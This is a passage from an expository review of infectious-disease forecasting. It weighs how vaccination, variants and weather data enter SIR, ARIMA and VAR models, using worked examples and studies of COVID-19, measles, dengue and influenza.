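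Castro and colleagues fitted the model to Spanish data up to 29 March 2020, about two weeks into the national lockdown. It gave a 26% chance that the existing measures would produce a peak and a 74% chance that they would only slow the epidemic. Spain closed all non-essential businesses on 30 March, and active cases peaked around 18 April. The peak doesn't show that the forecast was wrong, because the forecast assumed that the measures would stay the same, and an event with a 26% chance is not rare.

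The team then repeated the exercise with artificial data that contained no errors. The range of possible outcomes was still wide, so better data would not have solved the problem. This supports the claim that nobody can predict a turning point precisely from the early part of a wave. Probabilistic forecasts could still be useful, and Castro and colleagues recommend them. They also note that some common growth curves, such as the logistic, always level off. A forecaster using one of these will predict an end to the wave even when the restrictions are too weak to stop it.

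Predicting the end of the wave was difficult too. With data up to 9 May, three weeks after the peak, the Spanish model's estimates of when active cases would fall below 1,000 still spanned about three months.

People's behaviour may also change as cases fall. Fokas, Dikaios and Yortsos (2023), in *An algebraic formula, deep learning and a novel SEIR-type model*, point out that SEIR models with constant parameters predict an exponential end to a wave, while European data from the first wave show a slower one. They can reproduce the slow decline by letting the reproduction number rise again as infections fall, which they attribute to people relaxing their precautions. One of their formulas, fitted to Italian deaths up to 1 May 2020, stayed accurate until September, even though Italy had eased its lockdown. Another of their formulas and the standard logistic curve fitted the same early data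 but then became inaccurate, so a forecaster in May could not have chosen between the three by how well they fitted.

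## When vaccination changes who can be infected: measles and COVID-19

Vaccination only gradually reduces the number of people who can be infected, because clinics can give only so many doses a week. Forecasters usually have a fair idea of how many doses are coming next month, but they know less about that month's restrictions. How much the dose numbers improve a model's forecasts depends on where they enter its equations.

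### Vaccination in an SIR model

Vaccination adds one term to the first SIR equation:

dS/dt = −βSI/N − v

Here v is the number of susceptible people who become immune through vaccination each day. They move straight to the removed group. The modeller can work out v from delivery plans and vaccine trials.

Suppose R_t is 1.5 times the susceptible share of the population, so it is 1.2 when 80% are susceptible. Vaccination then removes 2% of the population from the susceptible group each week, about the pace of first doses in the US campaign. According to *The impact of COVID-19 vaccination in the US*, 51% of the population had received at least one dose by 4 June 2021, about 25 weeks after the campaign began. If people pass on the infection one week after catching it, each week's cases equal the previous week's times R_t.

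| Week | Susceptible share | R_t | Cases | Cases if 20% growth continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 1.20 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 1.14 | 1,404 | 1,440 |
| 4 | 0.72 | 1.08 | 1,777 | 2,074 |
| 6 | 0.68 | 1.02 | 2,015 | 2,986 |
| 7 | 0.66 | 0.99 | 2,055 | 3,583 |
| 8 | 0.64 | 0.96 | 2,034 | 4,300 |

R_t falls to 0.99 after seven weeks, and cases drop for the first time in week eight. An SIR forecast made in week zero predicts this decline, even though cases up to then had grown by a steady 20% a week. A random walk with drift on logged cases forecasts 4,300 cases for week eight, more than twice the actual number.

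The example leaves out the doses that go to people who are already immune and the fact that no vaccine works perfectly. If a fifth of the doses go to immune people and the vaccine protects 90% of the other recipients, only 1.44% of the population leaves the susceptible group each week, and R_t takes more than nine weeks to reach 1 instead of just under seven. The example also leaves out immunity from new infections, which lowers R_t further. In a city of one million, infections would immunize another 1.2% of people by week seven and bring R_t down to about 0.97.

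The factor of 1.5 may also change, because people may go out more once they feel protected. In *Vaccination strategies and transmission of COVID-19*, Kim and Lee (2021) found that mobility rose as vaccination progressed, which partly offset the direct benefit. In the example, 21% more mixing by week seven would keep R_t at 1.2, so cases would keep rising.

Modellers can add compartments to account for imperfect vaccines. *From policy to prediction* (2022) has separate compartments for partly and fully vaccinated people, both of whom can still catch COVID-19. It uses machine learning to predict the transmission rate from public health policies. In a retrospective test on US daily cases up to 35 days ahead, the average error was 34%. Adding mobility data reduced it to 21%, which suggests that behaviour still affected transmission substantially after vaccination began.

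### A ramp in ARIMA

An ARIMA model can represent vaccination with a regressor for the campaign. Schaffer, Dobbins and Pearson (2021), in *Interrupted time series analysis using autoregressive integrated moving average (ARIMA) models*, describe a ramp as well as the pulse and step used for lockdowns. The ramp is zero before the intervention and then rises by one in each period. In the example, the weekly change in logged cases, w, approximately follows

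w(t) = 0.18 − 0.027 × ramp(t) + e(t)

with a ramp that starts in week two. A step would be the wrong shape, since it would lower the growth rate once and then leave it there. But the ramp has to stop when the campaign runs out of willing people, or the model will forecast ever faster decline. Using the vaccinated share itself as the regressor avoids this, provided the forecaster has a sensible projection of it.

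Schaffer and colleagues use these terms to evaluate health policies after they are introduced. In week zero of a first vaccination campaign, an analyst has no data from which to estimate the vaccination effect of −0.027, just as there are no data on the effect of a lockdown before the first one. The analyst could calculate the vaccination effect from vaccine efficacy and the susceptible share of the population, but that amounts to taking it from an SIR model.

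Plain ARIMA can still pick up the slowdown as it appears in the counts. By week four of the example, weekly growth has fallen to 11%. A forecast that continues this rate is 3% too high one week ahead, 9% at two weeks and 33% at four. Differencing the logged cases twice also extends the slowdown, and gives a forecast of 2,070 cases for week eight, compared with the true 2,034. But that version is very sensitive to noise. If the week-four count were 5% too high, the forecast for week eight would be about 4,290.

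### Why a rising series is hard for a VAR

At the start of a vaccination campaign, there are no data from which a VAR could estimate the coefficient on vaccinations, the variable that Wang and colleagues proposed adding. Ten weeks later there are some data, but the vaccinated share has risen by about the same amount each week. Many other things may have followed the same trend, which would make the effect of vaccination hard to isolate.

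Suppose that over those ten weeks the vaccinated share rose steadily from 0 to 20%, the temperature rose steadily from 5°C to 15°C, and the weekly growth rate of cases fell by 0.27. An equation that attributes the whole fall to vaccination (−0.0135 per percentage point) fits exactly as well as one that attributes it to the weather (−0.027 per degree). Their forecasts agree as long as both trends continue. If the temperature drops back to 5°C in autumn and the vaccinated share stays at 20%, the first equation forecasts no change in the growth rate, while the second forecasts that it will rise by 0.27.

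Differencing, the usual treatment for a series that keeps rising, makes the problem worse here. It turns the vaccinated share into the share newly vaccinated each week, which is a constant 2% of the population, and the regression cannot separate the effect of a constant from its intercept.

Such a coefficient can be misleading. In *Vaccinations, Mobility and COVID-19 Transmission*, Guo, Deng and Gu (2021) regressed daily new cases in 124 countries on the cumulative number of doses 28 days earlier. Worldwide, every 1,000 additional doses were associated with 0.164 more cases. They suggest that vaccination increased mobility and so helped the virus spread. A simpler explanation is that the regression uses raw totals, and large countries have both more doses and more cases. The data also run from June 2020 to June 2021, so doses were zero for the first six months regardless of the number of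 cases. A forecast using this coefficient would predict more infections as a country vaccinated more people.

Cases can also influence vaccination. In one group of countries, Guo and colleagues found that past cases helped to predict vaccinations, perhaps because people hurry to get a dose during a surge. A VAR can represent this effect, which is an advantage over ARIMAX. For Peru, however, *Mathematical Modeling of COVID-19 Cases and Deaths and the Impact of Vaccinations* reports Granger tests with 15 lags in which past vaccinations helped to predict deaths but not cases. This would make sense if the vaccines prevented severe illness better than infection, but the result gives little reason to expect that adding vaccinations would improve case forecasts.

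Comparing countries that vaccinated at different speeds provides more variation. Kim and Lee compared members of the OECD and the European Union and a few other countries, and found that infections grew more slowly as the share of people with a first dose rose. Second doses appeared to have no further effect, except for vaccines from China, which had a clear effect only after two doses. A forecaster could use such an estimate for a country that has just started vaccinating, though it may not apply to a different vaccine or variant.

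Vaccination may also change the other coefficients in a VAR. *Phase-wise evaluation and optimization of non-pharmaceutical interventions to contain the COVID-19 pandemic* allows for this by fitting two VARs of transmission and mobility for each US state, one for the period before vaccination began and one for the period after. That is reasonable for studying the past, but a forecaster in the first weeks of a vaccination campaign would have almost no data for the post-vaccination model.

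### Vaccination in forecasts a few weeks ahead

Leaving vaccination out of a model may do little harm to forecasts a few weeks ahead. *Short-Term Covid-19 Forecast for Latecomers* tested whether the fully vaccinated share of the population in 45 countries was related to the ratio of an error-correction model's errors to those of a plain autoregression. There was no evidence of a relationship in most countries, and its direction varied among the others. The paper's explanation is that the modelled relations changed slowly and the forecasts adapted with them, because the model re-estimates its coefficients from recent data. Because the test used relative errors, both models could have become less accurate as vaccination progressed without the ratio changing.

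Robert, Chapman and colleagues (2024) included vaccination in *Predicting subnational incidence of COVID-19 cases and deaths in EU countries*. Their regression multiplies recent cases in and around a region by a factor that depends on vaccine coverage, past infections, testing, the dominant variant and other covariates. Vaccination therefore reduces cases by a percentage, as it does in an SIR model. They counted people as vaccinated only if they had received a second dose within the past 120 days or at least three doses in total, and allowed two weeks for protection to develop.

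On 25 forecast dates between October 2022 and April 2023, the full model's median score two weeks ahead was on average 37% better than that of a version without covariates, seasonality or spread between regions. The improvement comes from all of these together, so vaccination's contribution can't be separated out. The model held vaccination coverage at its latest value for the whole forecast. It could use existing differences in immunity between regions, but it could not predict a turn in case counts caused by future doses, like the one in the worked example.

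### Measles in London and Liverpool

Measles data cover decades before and after mass vaccination. London had epidemics roughly every year in the late 1940s, every two years from 1950 to 1968, and at irregular intervals after mass vaccination began. *A Simple Model for Complex Dynamical Transitions in Epidemics* (Earn, Rohani and colleagues, 2000) explained these changes with an SEIR model in which the transmission rate was higher during school terms than in the holidays.

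An epidemic uses up susceptible children, and births replace them. When births are numerous, enough susceptible children accumulate for another epidemic within a year. When there are fewer, it takes longer. Vaccinating a share p of newborns has the same effect as cutting births by that share. With ν for births and μ for the death rate, and β scaled so that the number of infections is βIS, the equation for susceptible people is

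dS/dt = ν(1 − p) − (βI + μ)S

Earn and colleagues then rescale every group, writing S = (1 − p)S′ and I = (1 − p)I′. Dividing through by 1 − p gives

dS′/dt = ν − (β(1 − p)I′ + μ)S′

This is the equation for an unvaccinated population with transmission rate β(1 − p). The epidemics follow the same pattern in both populations, with fewer cases in the vaccinated one. A 10% fall in the birth rate therefore shifts the cycle in the same way as vaccinating 10% of newborns.

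For London in 1950–68, the estimated average transmission rate was about 1,240 per year, which gives an R₀ of about 17 with an infectious period of five days. At this rate, the model produces a two-year cycle. The higher birth rate of the late 1940s raised the effective rate enough to produce an annual cycle. Liverpool had a higher birth rate than London until 1968, and its epidemics were roughly annual throughout. When vaccine uptake reached 60%, the effective rate fell to about 500. In that range the model has several possible cycles, and chance events can move an epidemic from one to another.

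Earn and colleagues explained these transitions after the fact, although they write that their model predicts them. They used births, vaccine uptake and cases that were already on record, and they explained the type of cycle without forecasting the number of cases in any particular week or year. Their result is still better evidence for the model than a close fit, because they estimated the transmission rate from 1950–68 and recorded births and vaccinations alone were enough to account for the different patterns before and after those years. A SARIMA model fitted to the same years would have kept forecasting a two-year cycle after 1968.

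Real forecasts along these lines look possible because health departments have birth records years before the children start school. Benjamin Bolker, a researcher on the study, called the model "one more tool in trying to predict the dynamics of disease" in the University of Florida's *New Mathematical Model Explains Changing Patterns In Epidemics* (2000). But the model also implies that in the irregular range that followed mass vaccination, even a forecaster with the right equations may be unable to tell which year will be a bad one.

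### Recent tests on measles and simulated epidemics

Dudley and Magdaleno (2026), in *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting*, compared an automatically selected ARIMA model of cumulative US measles cases with prices on Polymarket, a betting site. From January to April 2026, ARIMA's log score was about 34% better on average, and it was better in every month. Traders could have used news about outbreaks and vaccination rates, whereas the ARIMA model used only past counts. However, the market was small, and four months of one cumulative series is little evidence. The comparison did not include an SIR model or a model with vaccination data.

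*Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) tests language models' forecasts on a much larger set of measles data, 1,339 state-level seasons that began between 1928 and 1962. It leaves out 1963–65 because the first measles vaccine came into use in 1963, so it doesn't show how forecasts perform when a vaccine is introduced.

*ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) varies vaccination coverage, but in simulated epidemics. When language models forecast these outbreaks, their average error score was 1.08 at 25% coverage, 0.69 at 50% and 0.34 at 90%. Errors probably fell because high coverage leaves less room for a large outbreak. In epidemics without vaccination, only 7 of 24 language models beat a forecast that ran the SIR equations forward from day 20. The SIR forecast had a considerable advantage because it used the equations and starting values given in the language models' briefing, both of which real forecasters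 have to estimate.

### Forecasts and scenario projections

A forecast of what will happen includes uncertainty about vaccine uptake, behaviour and new variants, whereas a scenario projection estimates what would happen if these followed a specified path. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, set up in December 2020, asked several teams to make projections for the same scenarios, usually four at a time, and combined the results. Most of the models were compartmental.

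*Modeling of Future COVID-19 Cases, Hospitalizations, and Deaths* (Borchering, Viboud and colleagues, 2021) describes the scenarios for April to September 2021. Each combined one of two vaccination assumptions with a gradual 50% or 80% relaxation of precautions.

| Assumption | High vaccination | Low vaccination |
|---|---|---|
| First doses of Moderna or Pfizer per month | 50 million | 45 million |
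| Efficacy against symptoms, first/second dose | 75% / 95% | 50% / 85% |
| Johnson & Johnson doses per month | 10–20 million | 5 million |
| Johnson & Johnson efficacy | 70% | 60% |
| Maximum coverage in any group | 90% | 75% |

The teams converted these figures into flows out of the susceptible group, accounting for age and each state's vaccination rate. Borchering and colleagues warn that the results "should not be considered forecasts of the most likely outcome". The most useful result may be the difference between two scenarios. *Potential impact of annual vaccination with reformulated COVID-19 vaccines* describes a later round, which projected hospitalizations and deaths to April 2025 with no vaccine recommendation, a recommendation for people aged 65 and over, and a recommendation for everybody. An error that affects all three projections equally would matter less to someone choosing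 between the recommendations than to a hospital planning its beds.

*Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub* (Howerton, Contamin et al., 2023, *Nature Communications*) scored 14 rounds of projections. For cases, the combined projection's weighted interval score (WIS) was 46% lower than that of a naive model that held cases at their starting level. The combined projection also beat a model that continued the recent trend. In individual rounds, its WIS ranged from 86% below the naive model's to more than three times as high. Its 95% intervals contained 79% of outcomes, compared with about 40% for a typical individual model.

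The projections did worse than COVID-19 Forecast Hub forecasts made four weeks before each date, with a weighted interval score (WIS) 48% higher for cases. Those forecasts used newer data for most of the period, so the gap reflects the value of recent counts more than the quality of the models. The projections also gave poor warning of rises, identifying only 24% of increases across cases, hospitalizations and deaths.

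These scores cover only 31% of the material, drawn from the scenarios closest to what happened and the weeks before an unexpected variant became dominant. Howerton and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the scenarios afterwards may favour the projections. A health department reading the projections in advance would not have known which of the four scenarios to use.

### Delta and the two kinds of error

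A projection can miss because the assumed scenario did not happen or because the model was wrong about what would happen under that scenario. *Assessing model error in counterfactual worlds* (Howerton and Lessler, 2025) shows that the gap between projection and outcome is the sum of these two errors, and that they can cancel. Suppose a model projects 100,000 hospital admissions at 80% vaccine coverage, when the true figure at that coverage would have been 70,000. Coverage reaches only 70%, and 100,000 people are admitted. The projection matches the outcome because the lower coverage led to 30,000 more admissions, which offset the model's overestimate.

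The spring 2021 projections missed the later rise in cases mainly because their scenarios did not include the Delta variant. All four scenarios included Alpha as the only new variant and projected a sharp fall in cases by July. Cases fell in June to their lowest level since March 2020, but Delta became dominant on about 26 June and cases rose again. The errors from July onwards are therefore weak evidence of how well the models represented vaccination.

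But the models' projections were already inaccurate before Delta. They projected that cases would rise until May, but by mid-May cases were stable or falling nationally. Howerton and colleagues describe the projected Alpha wave as too long and too large, even though the scenarios included Alpha. Part of the error may still have come from the vaccination assumptions, since actual coverage was between the high and low paths in only 3 of the 13 weeks before Delta took over.

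By July the scenarios included Delta. *Projected resurgence of COVID-19 in the United States in July—December 2021* (Truelove, Smith and colleagues, 2021) reports projections from nine models that assumed Delta was 40% or 60% more transmissible than Alpha and that vaccination would level off at 70% or 80% of eligible people. The median projection for 4–31 July was 218,000 cases, but the actual number was 1,256,000.

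This time the scenarios' main assumptions were reasonable. Most later estimates of Delta's transmissibility fell within the assumed range. Vaccine coverage exceeded what either scenario assumed, which should have made the projections too high, yet they were almost six times too low. Most of the error therefore seems to have come from the models. Howerton and colleagues suggest that vaccine protection against infection faded faster than expected, that Delta differed from earlier variants in other ways, and that people changed their behaviour during the quiet early summer. Model error can't be entirely separated from scenario error, because the scenarios did not specify fading immunity and left each team to choose its own assumptions about protection against infection.

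Rerunning the July models with the vaccination coverage that actually occurred would better separate the two errors. The 2023 evaluation judged only the scenarios that came close to reality. Howerton and Lessler prefer either rerunning the models or estimating the missing outcomes from places with different coverage. But modellers doing the reruns now know about Delta and would have to avoid using that knowledge.

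## Dengue: what temperature, rain and humidity add to past cases

Dengue is a good test of whether data other than past cases can improve forecasts, because weather changes all the time and some countries have decades of dengue records to compare it with. Statistical models have few examples from which to estimate the effect of a vaccine, which a country introduces only once, or of a variant like Delta, which rarely appears.

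### From a warm month to a rise in cases

*Aedes* mosquitoes spread the dengue virus. Temperature affects how fast they breed, how long they live and how quickly the virus develops inside them. Finch, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Climate variation and serotype competition drive dengue outbreak dynamics in Singapore*, put the best temperature for transmission at about 29°C and the limits at 17.8°C and 34.5°C. Rain creates standing water where the mosquitoes breed, but very heavy rain can wash these breeding sites away.

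These steps take time because a larger generation of mosquitoes has to grow up, and the virus then needs 8–10 days to multiply inside a mosquito, according to Zaw, Lin and colleagues (2023) in *Dengue in Myanmar*. In *High-resolution climate–dengue modeling and mid-century projections under SSP5-8.5 in Costa Rica*, the weather variables that best explained monthly cases often came from two months earlier. A delay like this lets forecasters use weather that has already been measured. Because dengue cases don't affect the weather, ARIMAX can represent the relationship as well as a VAR can.

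The data needed to run an SIR-type model with mosquitoes are often unavailable, so most comparisons of dengue forecasts are between statistical models.

Adding temperature to past cases improved dengue forecasts in an early study in Guadeloupe. Gharbi, Quenel and colleagues (2011), in *Time series analysis of dengue incidence in Guadeloupe, French West Indies*, fitted a SARIMA model to weekly data from 2000 to 2006 and forecast 2007 in blocks of 13 weeks. Including the minimum temperature five weeks earlier cut the root mean squared error on the log scale from 0.85 to 0.72, so a typical forecast was off by a factor of about 2.1 instead of 2.3. But the test covered a single year, and minimum temperature was the best of several weather variables the team tried on that same year. With a five-week lag, temperatures already recorded at the time of the forecast also cover only the first five weeks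 of each block, so a real forecaster would have had to predict the temperature to forecast cases for the other eight.

### Thirty-nine models in Mexico

*Evaluating the performance of infectious disease forecasts* (Johansson, Reich and colleagues, 2016) describes a much longer test, using monthly dengue cases in Mexico from 1985 to 2012. Even before the large epidemics at the end of that period, the national total ranged from under 2,000 to over 50,000 cases a year. The researchers also had the average temperature, rainfall and relative humidity for each state and month.

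The team compared 39 models for the whole country and 39 for each of 17 states where dengue was common. Two were simple averages, one of all past months and one of the same calendar month in past years. Twelve used only weather, 16 used only past cases, and nine used both. The team first trained the models on the first five years of data. From 1990 to 2007, they refitted every model each month and forecast one to six months ahead, which gave 216 forecasts per model at each horizon. They kept the last five years, 2008–2012, for a final test of the models they had selected.

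Nationally, the calendar-month average explained about 24% of the variation in cases, and none of the weather-only models beat it. A model using only the previous month's cases did much better than the average one month ahead, but worse at two months. Adding seasonal terms improved the previous-month model at every horizon.

The best model across all states and horizons was a SARIMA model without weather variables. It predicts the year-on-year change in the logged monthly count from the year-on-year changes one month, one year and two years earlier. The coefficients on the one-year and two-year lags were negative in every state, so a year with a big increase tended to precede smaller seasons. Johansson and colleagues suggest that immunity explains this. If so, the negative coefficients reflect the loss of susceptible people, which an SIR model represents directly.

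Adding weather data to the best seasonal models left national forecasts about as accurate one to four months ahead. It generally made state-level forecasts worse.

For each state, the team picked the model with the lowest average error one to three months ahead, and nine of the 17 chosen models included a weather variable. In the final five years, these local models were more accurate than the common SARIMA model in most places one or two months ahead, but the common model did better at five and six months. Averaged over all locations, though, the common model was more accurate from one to six months ahead, by only 0.1% at one and two months and by more than 4% at three to six.

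The comparison tested more than weather, because eight of the local models had no weather variables and differed from the common model only in their autoregressive terms. The team had also chosen the local models for their short-range accuracy, so some loss at longer horizons was likely. Still, a real local effect of weather should have carried over into the final years, and the local model had a clear advantage in both periods only in Jalisco. In Michoacán, the local model with temperature did badly in the final test. Picking the best of 39 models for each state probably selected some weather variables that had matched past cases by chance.

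None of the models was good enough for planning far ahead. Three months before the peak season, the 95% interval typically ran from almost no cases to more than Mexico had ever recorded.

### What the seasonal terms already contain

Weather adds little to dengue forecasts based on past cases, even though mosquitoes depend on it heavily. Most of the variation in weather over a year repeats every year, so a seasonal model already accounts for its effect.

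Suppose the logarithm of this month's cases depends on the temperature two months ago, with a coefficient b. That temperature can be split into the normal value for the month, N, and a departure from normal, D:

bT(t−2) = bN(t−2) + bD(t−2)

The first part repeats every year, so a seasonal term can stand in for it without any temperature data. If the model takes the difference from the same month a year earlier, as the Mexican one does, N cancels out exactly:

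bT(t−2) − bT(t−14) = b[D(t−2) − D(t−14)]

A seasonal model already captures the effect of the normal yearly temperature cycle, so only departures from normal can improve its forecast. If b, the rise in the natural log of cases per 1°C, is 0.1 and the normal temperature rises by 8°C between the coolest and warmest months, that rise multiplies cases by about 2.2. A month 1°C warmer than normal raises cases by only about 10%.

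If the seasonal model's typical error is 0.4 on the log scale, or roughly 50%, temperature typically departs from its seasonal average by 1°C, and each degree changes log cases by b = 0.1, then knowing b and every departure exactly would reduce the error to √(0.4² − 0.1²), or 0.387. Errors in estimating b could easily cancel this 3% improvement. Temperature would add even less to a model that includes past cases, because a warm spell that began months ago has already raised those counts.

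The Mexican results fit this explanation well. Adding temperature to a model that had last month's cases but no seasonal terms improved the forecasts at every horizon. Adding it to a model that already had seasonal terms did not, because temperature mostly indicated the time of year.

A high correlation between weather and dengue is therefore a poor guide to how much weather will improve a forecast. The same is true of humidity in influenza models and, once there are several years of data, of weather in COVID-19 models.

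### VAR and SARIMAX in Rio de Janeiro

Chen and Moraga (2025), in *Assessing dengue forecasting methods*, compared a VAR with ARIMA, SARIMAX and several machine learning methods. They used weekly cases in Rio de Janeiro from 2016 to 2023, with temperature and humidity as covariates. They trained each model on the latest six years of data, moving the training window forward a week at a time through 2022 and 2023. The VAR and SARIMAX each had two versions, one of which added weather from the previous one to four weeks.

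The table gives the mean absolute error in weekly cases. It lists the LSTM, a neural network, first with past cases only and then with weather data as well. Over the eight years, Rio averaged about 295 cases a week.

| Weeks ahead | ARIMA | SARIMAX | SARIMAX, lagged weather | VAR | VAR, lagged weather | LSTM, cases only | LSTM with weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78 | 79 | 82 | 78 | 78 | 86 | 71 |
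| 2 | 115 | 115 | 115 | 118 | 109 | 102 | 90 |
| 3 | 144 | 143 | 137 | 149 | 137 | 127 | 115 |
| 4 | 175 | 174 | 160 | 179 | 168 | 159 | 149 |
| 8 | 309 | 317 | 279 | 314 | 295 | 301 | 293 |
| 12 | 397 | 408 | 375 | 392 | 386 | 418 | 411 |

Chen and Moraga conclude that the weather data made SARIMAX significantly more accurate than ARIMA. The table gives little support for this in the version without lags, which tied with ARIMA up to four weeks ahead and was slightly worse after that. Its only advantage was a percentage error lower by at most about one point over the first three weeks. The table gives more support for the lagged version, whose error was 9% lower than ARIMA's at four weeks, 10% lower at eight and 5% lower at twelve.

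The lagged VAR beat ARIMA by 3% to 5% from two weeks onwards. Its percentage error was usually worse, at 24% against ARIMA's 18% at one week and 49% against 36% at four. The VAR must have been less accurate in weeks with few cases and more accurate in weeks with many, which a health department might well accept. However, Chen and Moraga report that the VAR's 95% intervals contained only about 75% of outcomes, compared with 87% to 92% for ARIMA's.

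Even these modest gains may not come from weather. The paper's ARIMA model has no seasonal terms, whereas its SARIMAX model has both seasonal terms and weather. The study has no SARIMA model without weather, so it can't separate the effect of weather from that of the seasonal terms. The VAR has no seasonal terms either, and its temperature series could have been standing in for the time of year, as temperature did in Mexico.

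The methods section also doesn't specify whether the SARIMAX model used weather forecasts or the values recorded later. The model needs one or the other because predicting cases 12 weeks ahead with lags of up to four weeks requires temperatures from at least eight weeks after the forecast date. A VAR normally produces its own weather forecasts, so its smaller gain may be more realistic.

The machine learning results are even harder to attribute to weather. The LSTM's forecasts improved by 17% at one week when it was given temperature and humidity, but by only 2% at twelve weeks. It did worse with weather from earlier weeks than with weather from the same week, the opposite of what the biology of dengue would suggest. Adding weather to a random forest raised its one-week error from 89 cases to 410, more than the average weekly count. Unhelpful inputs usually have little effect on a random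 forest, so the problem was probably in how the team set it up.

Averaging the ARIMA and cases-only LSTM forecasts, without any weather data, gave an error 11% lower than ARIMA's at one week and 12% lower at four weeks. Neither lagged weather model achieved as large an improvement at those horizons.

### Climate and virus types in Singapore

The results from Singapore look much more favourable to climate data. Finch and colleagues forecast weekly cases from 2009 to 2022 with a model that used the weather and the mix of dengue viruses in circulation. Its forecasts eight weeks ahead scored 32% better than a seasonal baseline's.

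Dengue has four types, called serotypes. Infection with one gives lifelong immunity to that type but only temporary protection against the others. When a new serotype becomes dominant, few people are immune to it, so the model included the number of weeks since the dominant serotype last changed. It also included the maximum temperature and the number of dry days over the previous 12 weeks, and an index of Pacific sea temperatures. The index rises during El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific that usually brings Singapore hotter, drier weather.

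The relationships were nonlinear. Risk was highest at a maximum temperature of around 32°C and lower in very hot or very cool periods. It was also higher after about 30 dry days in three months than after more than 45. In an ordinary VAR or ARIMAX model, each extra degree has the same effect, so the model would miss such a peak unless the analyst added nonlinear terms.

To find out what each kind of data contributed, the team also tested a model with climate but no serotypes and one with serotypes but no climate. They scored them with the continuous ranked probability score, which is similar to the WIS. With no lead time, the improvements over the baseline were:

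| Model | Improvement over seasonal baseline |
|---|---|
| Climate and serotypes | 60% |
| Climate only | 54% |
| Serotypes only | 49% |

The 54% cannot all be credited to climate. The three models in the table also had a term for each year, estimated from that year's cases so far. The baseline used only the average seasonal pattern, so it could not adjust for a bad year. Johansson and colleagues' best model in Mexico used recent cases as well as season, and would have been a much harder baseline to beat.

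Comparing the models with each other gives a better measure of what climate adds. If the baseline's error is 100, the serotype model's is 51 and the full model's is 40, so adding climate reduced the error by about 22%. That gain is substantial, but these were not true forecasts because they used weather up to and including the week they were predicting.

At six to eight weeks ahead, the climate-only model did as well as the full model. Finch and colleagues attribute the tie largely to the yearly term. When they removed it, the climate-only model did worse than the full model at every horizon. The share of the 32% gain due to climate alone remains unknown. Forecasts from a model with the seasonal and yearly terms but no covariates would show what climate added at eight weeks, but the team fitted such a model to the data without including it in the forecast comparison.

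Climate also explained little about why some years were worse than others. Adding the climate variables left the variation in the yearly term almost unchanged (a ratio of 1.01), while adding both climate and serotypes reduced it to 0.68 of its original size. These ratios describe the fit to past data, but they suggest that immunity matters more than weather for the total number of dengue cases in a year.

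In the forecasting test, the team used only weather known on the forecast date at each horizon. For a forecast four weeks ahead, for example, they replaced the 12-week average temperature with the average of the latest eight weeks. However, they had compared 505 versions of the model, apparently using data that included the test years, which may have made the covariates look more useful than they would have been in real time.

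### Unusual years and longer lead times

Seasonal terms already account for normal weather, so weather data should help most when the weather is abnormal. In Singapore, for example, climate data helped the model predict the timing and size of the 2016 peak during the El Niño of 2015–16, whereas the serotype-only model predicted a peak around July that did not happen. These predictions had no lead time. When predicting eight weeks ahead, the full model first overestimated and then underestimated the peaks of late 2015 and 2016.

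In São Paulo, a model using past cases and weather outperformed SARIMA and neural networks. *Dengue forecasting in São Paulo city* (Baquero, Santana and Chiaravalloti-Neto, 2018) reports that the model predicted epidemics larger than any the city had seen. A seasonal average can't predict a record epidemic, but past cases may have contributed as much to the forecast as the weather, since case counts usually reveal a large epidemic before it peaks.

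Longer lead times should also favour weather, because recent cases lose their value as the horizon grows. The best evidence for this comes from four Colombian cities. Beal, Osorio and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Dengue*, built a separate model for each city and calendar month, so the average season was already accounted for. They compared random forests that could use climate data and past cases with a simple autoregression. The share of city-months in which the climate model explained more of the variation was:

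| Lead time | Climate model better |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 12.5% |
| 3 months | 54% |
| 6 months | 70% |

Sea surface temperatures were the most useful climate variables at longer lead times. They change slowly, so a current reading, unlike last week's rainfall, helps predict conditions several months ahead.

But the autoregression was a weak baseline at three and six months, where it did no better than the long-term average in about half of the cases. When the team scored the whole range of each forecast, the climate models did worse than the autoregression at three months and better only at six, where their median score was 18% better than that of the historical distribution for that city and month.

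The test probably overstates how well the climate models forecast, too. Each model had at most 16 years of data, and the team searched sea temperatures around the world for regions that matched dengue in one city. With so few years and so wide a search, chance matches are likely, even though the team checked against shuffled data. They also tested each year with a model trained on all the other years, including later ones that a forecaster would not have had.

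### Weather data on the day of the forecast

Zaw and colleagues fitted ARIMA models to monthly dengue data from Myanmar for 2012 to 2017, with the last 12 months as the test period. They forecast only one month ahead because early trials at two and three months were much less accurate. Adding weather data improved the forecasts in all three regions they tested, most clearly in Yangon, but they describe the improvements as small. Getting the weather data in time was as much of a problem as the small size of the gain.

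Even these gains may be overstated, because the team tried many combinations of variables and lags and reported the ones that did best in the test year. For the Ayeyarwady and Mandalay regions, the best combination included rainfall in the month being forecast, which would not be known a month in advance.

Where the weather was measured also matters. Khamthong and Phramrung (2026), in *Spatial representativeness matters for Climate-Driven Dengue Forecasting*, found that forecast accuracy in one Thai province depended on how well the weather data represented the area, as well as on how strongly weather and dengue were related. Wang and colleagues' use of Washington's temperature for the whole US is an extreme case of the same problem. In Myanmar, several states had no usable weather station data.

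Satellite data could fill such gaps, but Zaw and colleagues considered them too difficult for the national dengue programme to process quickly. The programme also struggled to get up-to-date readings from existing weather stations. Zaw and colleagues concluded that adding weather may not be worth the effort for forecasts one month ahead, and that ARIMA with past cases was a simple and effective method.

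## Influenza: humidity in a compartmental model and weather in ARIMA

The dengue studies mostly added weather to statistical models, but an SIR-type model can also use weather to adjust the transmission rate. The best-tested example is humidity in influenza models. By 2017, researchers at Columbia University had been forecasting US influenza in real time with such a model for five years.

### A transmission rate that depends on humidity

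In laboratory experiments, influenza virus survives longer and spreads more easily between guinea pigs when the air is dry. Cold winter air holds little water vapour, and heating it indoors adds none, so indoor air is also dry in winter.

Pei, Cane and Shaman (2019), in *Predictability in process-based ensemble forecast of influenza*, describe the model with two equations:

dS/dt = (N − S − I)/L − β(t)IS/N

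dI/dt = β(t)IS/N − I/D

This is an SIRS model, in which immunity wears off and people become susceptible again. N − S − I is the number of immune people, L is how long immunity lasts on average, and D is the average infectious period, so 1/D is the γ of the SIR model. Humidity enters through the basic reproduction number:

R₀(t) = β(t)D = e^(a·q(t) + b) + R₀min

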